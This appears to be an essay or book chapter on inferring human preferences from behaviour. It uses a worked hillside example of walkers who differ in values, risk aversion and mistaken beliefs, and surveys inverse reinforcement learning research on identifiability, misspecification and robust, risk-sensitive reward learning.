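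Suppose one horse is at 4 to 1 to win and, if it wins, another is at 9 to 1 to come second. For a bet on both results, a risk-neutral bettor with mistaken beliefs multiplies the two returns, 5 × 10, and requires odds of 49 to 1. A bettor who enjoys risk likes the long combined odds for their own sake and accepts less, about 39 to 1 under an exponential utility that Snowberg and Wolfers found to fit the win bets reasonably well.

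The model with mistaken beliefs predicted the prices of exactas and other combined bets better than the model with utility curvature alone. This is good evidence against explaining the bets by curvature alone. It is weaker evidence that bettors hold false beliefs, since Snowberg and Wolfers note that the inflated probabilities may instead reflect a preference for certain gambles. The prices also reflect the betting market as a whole, so we can infer little from them about any one person.

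The comparison with insurance is still useful because giving small chances extra weight makes bettors bold and insurance buyers careful. The unlikely event is a win for bettors but a loss for insurance buyers. Someone who always plans for the worst would never bet on a 100-to-1 horse.

### Watching the same person in several environments

The observer can also leave the walker's information alone and change the hill. If the reward stays the same, it has to explain the person's choices on both hills. For a soft-optimal demonstrator who knows the dynamics of both, this gives one equation for every state and action:

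log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − β Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − β Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′)

The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two environments. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations and 2n unknown values V. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to an added constant, as can two different discount factors in the same environment. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) expresses "sufficiently different" as a condition that a computer can check. The matrix of the equations must have rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. On a grid of 100 cells, two environments met this condition when random steps replaced 40% of moves in one and 20% in the other.

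The condition always fails if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what the person does. A walker's liking for windy days would not change any of their choices, so it cannot be inferred from their behaviour in any number of environments. Good predictions may still be possible. In a simulated grid with wind, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the reward, but after observing experts under four wind patterns they could predict behaviour under a new one.

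*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the observer design the environments and separates two kinds of ambiguity about the reward. No experiment can determine the reward's scale or a constant added to it, but these do not affect behaviour. The remaining ambiguity exists only because one experiment provides too little information. If the observer can choose any dynamics, a small, logarithmically growing number of experiments removes it.

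*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies the more realistic case of a fixed list of environments. Its algorithm first tries each environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in rotation did with 100. This version often picked mazes with no route to any goal. An expert who knows there is no route wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is better than another.

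All these results assume that the demonstrator knows the dynamics of every environment. A person who wrongly believes an unsolvable maze has a way through will walk up to the wall and stay near it, and the observer will conclude that they like those cells.

The hillside shows how such a mistake can remain hidden. Suppose the observer also watches each walker on a safer hill, where the real chance of a fall is 0.1%. There are two unknowns: the penalty for the ledge itself and the cost of a fall. The two hills provide two equations. An observer who assumes correct beliefs and plain averages would conclude:

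| Walker | Ledge costs at 1% | Ledge costs at 0.1% | Inferred penalty for the ledge | Inferred cost of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 300 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 300 |
| C, if C triples every chance | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 300 |
| C, if C adds two percentage points | 3 | 2.1 | 2 | 100 |
| C, if C believes 3% on every ledge | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The second hill correctly separates A from the person who dislikes ledges, but it can make C look like either of them, or like someone who does not mind falling at all. More hills would not expose the error. If C believes that the chance of falling is a + bp wherever the real chance is p, then C assigns the ledge a penalty of 100a + 100bp. A well-informed person would assign the same penalty if they counted 100a against the ledge itself and 100b against a fall.

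The observer would notice a conflict only if C's beliefs about the chances did not rise in a straight line with the real chances. The insurance estimates suggest that they might nearly do so, since the inflated figures of 8%, 11% and 16% are each six percentage points above the real chance. If those figures were beliefs, an observer who compared many hills would interpret the extra six points as a dislike of ledges.

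Rolland and colleagues allow for small errors in the observer's estimate of the dynamics, but not in the demonstrator's. The problem is smaller if the observer announces the odds on each hill, because C then has no old belief to carry over.

The active method is also limited for dangerous tasks, because collecting more demonstrations can't correct an error about a part of the reward that no available environment reveals. A laboratory can easily change the friction or weight of an object, and a driving simulator can change the road conditions. But an observer who may only use ledges a metre above soft grass never learns how much the walker minds a serious fall. People may also mind a simulated fall much less than a real one.

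### Asking people for their probabilities

The observer can also ask the walker how likely a fall is. In principle, the answer then makes it possible to find α, because the walks give qc/α = 3, the certain injury gives c, and the answer gives q. If c is 100 and the walker says 1%, then α is 1/3.

Any error in the answer then becomes an error in the estimated risk attitude. If C acts on 3% but says 2%, the observer calculates an α of 2/3 and concludes that C is mildly risk-averse. Rounding alone could cause this, since few people distinguish carefully between 1% and 3%. The observer can reduce the problem by asking about many situations and checking whether the answers predict the choices. If a walker gives higher figures for some ledges than for others but avoids them all equally, the walker is probably not acting on the stated probabilities.

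In their survey, Barseghyan and colleagues suggest combining such answers with records of real choices, so that researchers can estimate risk attitudes with fewer assumptions. They also say that the stability of risk attitudes across contexts is under-researched. In their insurance study, the model needed random noise partly because individual households chose inconsistently across types of cover. A household might seem careful about its car but relaxed about its home. An α measured from bets with a logbook may therefore be a poor guide to how the same person treats a ledge.

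### Whether caution fades with practice

A false belief can change with experience, while a stable value or risk attitude should not. If C takes detours less often as C learns how rarely people fall, a mistaken belief is a good explanation for the earlier detours.

This can take a long time. Suppose C's belief is as firm as if C remembered 100 ledge walks with three falls. After 100 new ledge walks with one fall, C's estimate is 4 in 200, or 2%, and C takes the detour half the time. After 300 new walks with three falls, the estimate is 1.5%, and C still takes the detour on 38% of walks. A perfectly consistent C never takes the ledge and so never learns from practice. False beliefs that make people careful may therefore last longer than those that make people reckless, because a reckless person soon sees the results.

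Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that a demonstrator who is still learning can reveal more than an expert. In their simplest example, there are two actions, and normally one is more likely to bring an apple and the other a banana. If both actions are in fact equally likely to bring either fruit, an expert has no reason to prefer one action, so their choices reveal nothing. A learner who receives an apple and then repeats the action probably likes apples, and one who switches probably prefers bananas. Similarly, a walker who falls and then avoids the ledge is probably not the person in the earlier table who would enjoy a fall.

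The observer has to know that the demonstrator is learning. In a simulated grid with 25 possible reward functions, an observer who wrongly assumed the demonstrator's behaviour was fixed gave the true function a probability barely above the 4% expected from guessing. The early demonstrations were the most misleading. Observers who modelled the learning but got its details wrong still did well in most cases. All the demonstrators were simulated and learned the value of each action directly, without forming explicit beliefs about the environment's dynamics.

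There is some evidence that experience changes people's internal models. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023), ten participants steered a robot arm that drifted to one side. In one condition, the robot exaggerated the drift at first to make it easier to notice. Participants' commands approached the best ones faster in this condition than without the exaggeration.

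But caution can fade because a person's preferences change, so fading caution does not prove that they held a false belief. Tian and colleagues use the same learning model for changes in what a person believes about the robot and changes in what they want, and they simulate both. A walker who takes the ledge more often each month may have learned that falls are rare or may have become used to heights.

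The observer can separate these by controlling what the person sees. Somebody who is getting used to heights needs time on the ledge, but Walker C only needs information. A counter at the fork showing how many people have crossed and how many have fallen should be enough, even if C has never stepped onto the ledge. It would also spare C the three falls, if C trusts the counter and does not expect to be clumsier than other people.

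## What a machine does when it learns the wrong explanation

A machine may have to plan somebody's walks before anyone has run these tests. Suppose it has watched one of the three walkers take the detour on 73% of walks, has settled on one explanation, and knows that the real chance of a fall is 1%. It then plans with the values and risk attitude it inferred, but replaces any false belief about that chance with the real 1%. If it concludes that the walker is A or B, it puts the ledge at 3 and chooses the detour, whereas if it concludes that the walker is C, it puts the ledge at 1 and chooses the ledge.

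### The cost of each wrong diagnosis

The table shows how much worse off each mistake leaves the walker per walk, compared with the better option. The comparison uses the real chance of a fall and the walker's own values and risk attitude. In the last column, the ledge carries no risk of a fall but is certain to cause an injury one hundredth as bad.

| Real walker | Machine's conclusion | Ledge with a 1% chance of a fall | Certain small injury |
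|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0 | 1 |
| A | C | 1 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 | 1 |
| B | C | 1 | 0 |
| C | A | 1 | 1 |
| C | B | 1 | 0 |

A machine that mistakes C for A gives up 2 on every walk to avoid an average harm of 1. C was already making the same bad trade because of a false belief, which the machine has turned into a permanent penalty for falling.

A machine that mistakes A for C tries to correct a belief that A never held. It takes the ledge, which saves 2 but loses 3 by A's values, and so disregards A's real value for safety.

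A machine that mistakes B for A still chooses the right path on the ledge, so its error appears only in other situations. It treats a fall as three times as bad as B does, even when chance plays no part. It therefore accepts a loss of 2 to avoid a certain injury that B counts as a loss of 1.

Mistaking A for C and mistaking C for A lead to equal losses when the chance of a fall is 1%, but the losses can differ on hills with other chances. Suppose the detour still carries a penalty of 2. A machine that takes C for A uses the detour whenever the chance is above 0.67%. Just above that point, C accepts the penalty of 2 to avoid an average harm of 0.67, so C can lose at most about 1.33 per walk. A machine that takes A for C uses the ledge until the chance reaches 2%, where A bears an average harm of 6 to avoid the penalty of 2, a loss of 4. If the two mistakes are equally likely, the larger possible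 loss to A is a reason to lean towards caution.

### Why copying hides the mistake

A machine that only copies the demonstrator doesn't need to explain the demonstrator's behavior. On the original hill, it gives A and B what they want and repeats C's unnecessary detours. Anyone who compares its walks with the demonstrator's will find that they match in all three cases.

Now suppose someone installs a handrail that reduces the chance of a fall to 0.1%. A and B would put the ledge at 0.3, and C would put it at 0.1 if C knew the real chance. All three should now take the ledge, but the copying machine still takes the detour.

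Economists have the same difficulty with new policies. Rawat and Rust explain that a model which only summarises past behaviour can predict a policy's effect if the policy has varied enough in the past. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, with little variation, so past behaviour is a poor guide to the effect of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car buyers' preferences and used them to calculate how buyers would respond to tax changes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Such a forecast depends on having the right explanation. If buyers avoid a car because they overestimate its running costs, a model that assumes their beliefs are correct will treat this as a dislike of the car.

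Learning a reward does not help much if the observer has seen only one environment. In simulations in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, copying did about as well as reward learning when all the environments revealed the same things about the reward, but stopped improving when they revealed different things. After 100 demonstrations, the worst shortfall across 1,000 new environments was 0.151 units of reward for copying an expert from one environment, 0.182 for a reward learned from one environment, and 0.032 for a reward learned from ten environments in rotation. The experts knew the dynamics, so these results don't show how well either method would work with demonstrators like C.

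### How wrong an inferred reward can be

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how far an inferred reward can be from the true one when the observer's behavioural model is slightly wrong. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies in the same order and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a random guess would typically have an error of about 0.5.

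The distance calculation first removes differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping terms. It then scales both reward functions to the same length and takes half the straight-line distance between them. The result bounds the harm that a wrong reward can do. If a machine switches to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high as the old one, the person's loss is at most a fixed multiple of the distance, measured as a share of the gap between their best and worst policies.

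One of their theorems concerns an observer who assumes the wrong dynamics. If the demonstrator plans with different dynamics, the observer cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. This holds however small the difference is, and even if it affects only one action in one state. The theorem has two main conditions:

- The behavioural model must depend only on the average reward of each action, and not on how the rewards for different outcomes make up that average. Optimal and soft-optimal choice both meet this condition.
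- The reward must be free to depend on where an action leads, and the observer must not rule out any reward function in advance.

The hillside example shows why the theorem holds. C believes the chance of a fall is 3%, and values a fall at −100 and a safe crossing at 0. Imagine a second person with the same belief who values a fall at 94 and a safe crossing at −6. Both value the ledge at −3, so they take the detour equally often. At the real chance of 1%, the ledge is worth −1 to C and −5 to the second person. The machine should therefore take the ledge for C and the detour for the second person, even though they behave identically.

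Skalse and Abate give an example on a grid where the ground is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives 1 for each of these three moves. Another gives −1 for going straight right, 3 for going up and right, and 1 for going down and right. In both, the mirrored moves to the left have the opposite rewards. A step to the right therefore averages 1 under either function and a step to the left averages −1, so the two lead to the same behaviour on slippery ground. On firm ground, where every step goes straight, the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

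This problem would remain even if the machine knew exactly what the demonstrator believes. In the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) proves that, for any observed behaviour and any change in the dynamics, some reward functions that fit the behaviour differ under the new dynamics by a distance arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. The result applies to correcting C's belief, because the machine infers C's reward from plans that assume 3% and then uses it to plan with 1%. Even after a correct diagnosis, the machine needs a further assumption, such as that C has no feelings about a safe crossing.

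These are worst-case results, and when the error in the dynamics is small, the worst cases involve demonstrators with unusual preferences. Suppose the demonstrator believes that the chance of a fall is 1.01% when it is really 1%. Someone who gains 199 from a safe crossing and loses 19,801 from a fall would value the ledge at −3 under that belief but at −1 under the real chance, so the small error changes which choice looks better. An observer who assumes that a safe crossing is worth 0 rules this person out. The same error then changes the inferred penalty for a fall by only 1%, whereas a belief of 3% triples it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their result, but note that the observer must make sure the true reward is still among the candidates.

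Skalse and Abate show in another theorem that an arbitrarily small error in the predicted policy, whatever its source, can produce a reward error close to 1. This holds for any behavioural model in which small changes to the reward cause small changes in behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a similar finding for tasks with continuous actions.

The proof uses people who are almost indifferent. Someone who prefers the detour by 0.001 takes it on 50.025% of walks, and someone who prefers the ledge by 0.001 takes the detour on 49.975%. A slight error in the observer's model can therefore lead the observer to infer the opposite preference. Ruling out reward functions with very small numbers doesn't help, because shaping terms can make the numbers large without affecting any choice. But a machine that chose the wrong path for either person would leave them only 0.001 worse off.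 The theorem is less worrying for the three walkers, for whom the paths differ in value by 1.

Some errors in the behavioural model are harmless. An observer can be completely wrong about the amount of noise, σ, and still rank every policy correctly, because assuming twice the noise only doubles every inferred reward. On the hillside, this holds only if the observer infers the penalty for the detour as well as the penalty for a fall. If the observer fixes the detour penalty at 2 and wrongly assumes that σ = 2, they will conclude that A's penalty for a fall is 400.

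More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that assuming a demonstrator is soft-optimal is harmless exactly when the demonstrator acts like a soft-optimal person whose reward is close to the demonstrator's own. On the hillside, B acts like somebody who counts a fall as 300. Assuming B is risk-neutral is therefore harmless only where the difference between 100 and 300 hardly affects how the machine ranks its options.

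*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a more reassuring theorem for such cases. If a single nearby reward explains the expert's behaviour in every available environment, the extra loss from learning that reward is at most a fixed multiple of the expert's shortfall. More demonstrations cannot remove this loss. If C slightly overestimated every chance of a fall by the same proportion, a slightly higher cost of falling would explain C's choices on every hill. The machine would plan about as well as C and keep C's unnecessary detours.

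### Choosing without settling on one explanation

Most methods pick one reward function that fits the data and plan as though it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set R of reward functions that fit. The machine chooses the decision x that minimises

the largest value, over all r in R, of L(r, x)

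where L(r, x) is the loss from decision x if r is the true reward. For planning, this loss is the difference between the best achievable average reward and the average reward that x achieves, and the machine can calculate both for an environment with new dynamics. The smallest achievable worst-case loss also measures how much the data leave open. If it is too large, the machine needs more information.

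In their example, an agent called Alice has unknown preferences for three kinds of object on a road. The task is to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left, and the true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, leave every value from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward function consistent with the feedback could be wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes both positive and negative values, the feedback does not determine which policy Alice prefers.

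The three walkers are a harder test, because they differ in beliefs and risk attitude as well as reward. We can still calculate the loss from each path by each person's own standards. The last row is the person from an earlier section who loves ledges but expects to fall half the time:

| Possible walker | Loss if the machine takes the ledge | Loss if it takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
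| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| Loves ledges, expects to fall | 0 | 48 |

If only A, B and C are on the list, the two paths tie, since each has a worst-case loss of 1. On other hills with the same detour, the robust machine would take the ledge if the chance of a fall were below 1% and the detour if it were above 1%. It would act as though the penalty for a fall were 200, halfway between C's figure and A's.

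If we add the person who loves ledges to the candidates, the machine takes the ledge to avoid a possible loss of 48. This person is hardly credible, but the rule compares only the possible losses and ignores how likely each explanation is. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume that the machine has no probabilities for the candidates. An observer who is confident that such people are rare would do better to use that knowledge.

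The machine could also hedge between the explanations by tossing a coin at the fork. This would halve the worst average loss for A and C, but it could be worse for B, who is risk-averse, than either path. If B treats the coin toss as part of the gamble, the worst third of cases contains all the falls and many detours, and its average cost is about 3.47, compared with 3 for the ledge alone and 2 for the detour.

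A robust rule therefore cannot solve the machine's problem here, but it does give a reason to ask questions first. Choosing wrongly between A and C loses 300 in total over 300 walks, which would justify a good deal of effort to find out whether the walker believes the sign.

### What the machine should inherit

False beliefs are usually the easiest to deal with. C wants to avoid falls and save effort, and those values favour the ledge once C knows the real chance of falling. The machine should normally plan with the real chance and explain why, since otherwise C will think it reckless. But it needs good evidence that the walker is mistaken, because the walker may know something about the ledge that the machine doesn't, or may be A.

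The machine should keep A's value for safety. An observer may find it excessive to count a fall as 300, but no fact about the hill makes that number wrong.

B's risk aversion is the disputed case. Buchak defends it, starting from the idea that decision theory does not dictate what people should want. A person who knows what they want still has to decide how much a chance of doing well makes up for a chance of doing badly. For Buchak, taking a plain average is only one rational way to decide this. On this view, a machine that takes B along the ledge overrides a preference, as does one that ignores A's fear of falling.

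The strongest objection comes from repeated choices, where good and bad luck tend to even out. Suppose that falls are independent and that their costs add up. The table gives the total cost to B of always taking one path, with α = 1/3 throughout:

| Number of walks | Always the detour | Always the ledge, if B judges each walk separately | Always the ledge, if B judges the total |
|---|---|---|---|
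| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 200 | 300 | 210 |
| 300 | 600 | 900 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,350 |

B's rule favours the detour when B applies it to each walk separately, but the ledge when B applies it to all 300 walks together. Taking the detour 300 times therefore leaves B with a total result that B considers worse than taking the ledge every time. A machine that makes thousands of small decisions for someone could lose a lot this way.

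This objection has limits. If the first fall is fatal, there are no later walks to make up for it. If the 1% reflects doubt about whether the whole ledge is sound, the walks will tend to go well or badly together, so taking more of them will not spread the risk. And if a machine guides 300 different people once each, about three of them will fall, and the other people's safe crossings will not make up for their injuries.

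I think the objection is a good argument against applying risk aversion to one small decision at a time, but not against risk aversion itself. Where losses add up, the machine can respect B's attitude by applying it to the total. It then takes the ledge for a long series of walks and the detour for a single one. This doesn't explain why B, when walking alone, takes the detour day after day. B may judge each walk separately out of habit and might welcome the machine's choice of the ledge, or B may care about each day's risk for its own sake.

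The machine should not treat B as A, whether risk aversion is an error or a legitimate preference. If it is an error, the machine should take the ledge for B, and if it is a legitimate preference, the machine should take the detour but accept the certain small injury. Neither view justifies making B give up 2 to avoid a certain harm of 1.

### Setting the machine's caution by design

A designer can avoid inferring the person's risk attitude by choosing the machine's risk attitude directly. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a method that learns a reward from human comparisons and then plans with CVaR. After each attempt at a task, a person says whether they prefer it to a fixed reference attempt. In the model, the answer depends only on the difference in total reward between the two attempts, plus noise. The designer sets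 α, and the machine looks for the policy with the best average result over the worst fraction α of attempts.

Comparing finished attempts separates values from risk aversion and mistaken beliefs, because the outcomes are already known. Suppose we ask the walkers how many detours would be as bad as one fall. A says 150, while B and C both say 50. A's answer is higher because A values safety more, and neither B's risk aversion nor C's false belief affects the answers.

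However, the designer cannot tell B from C by their answers, and still has to decide how to treat them. With α = 1, the machine takes the ledge for both, which is right for C but overrides B. With α = 1/3, it takes the detour for both, which is right for B but leaves C worse off by an average of 1 per walk. Setting α = 1/3 can also make the machine too careful for A. If the chance of a fall is 0.5%, A puts the ledge at 1.5 and would take it, but the machine triples this to 4.5 and takes the detour.

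People may not judge finished attempts as the model assumes. C might see someone walk safely along the ledge and still prefer the detour, because C thinks the walker was lucky. The method would then learn a penalty for the ledge itself, and the learned reward would again include C's false belief.

Mistakes of this kind matter more when the machine is cautious. CVaR can give a bad outcome up to 1/α times its ordinary weight, so an error about how bad a fall is can count up to three times as much when α = 1/3. Ni and Lai prove an upper limit on the machine's total shortfall when an adversary reverses some of the answers, assuming known dynamics and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The part of the limit due to ordinary noise grows in proportion to 1/√α, and the part due to reversed answers grows in proportion to 1/α. Moving from α = 1 to α = 1/3 raises the first part by about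 73% and triples the second. Their algorithm gives less weight to answers about attempts whose reward is still very uncertain, which consistently reduced the shortfall in simulations of four kinds of attack.

The designer must also decide what counts as one attempt, since Ni and Lai apply CVaR to the total reward of an attempt. A machine with B's values and α = 1/3 takes the detour if an attempt is a single walk, but if an attempt is a year of 300 walks, it does better by always taking the ledge than by always taking the detour.
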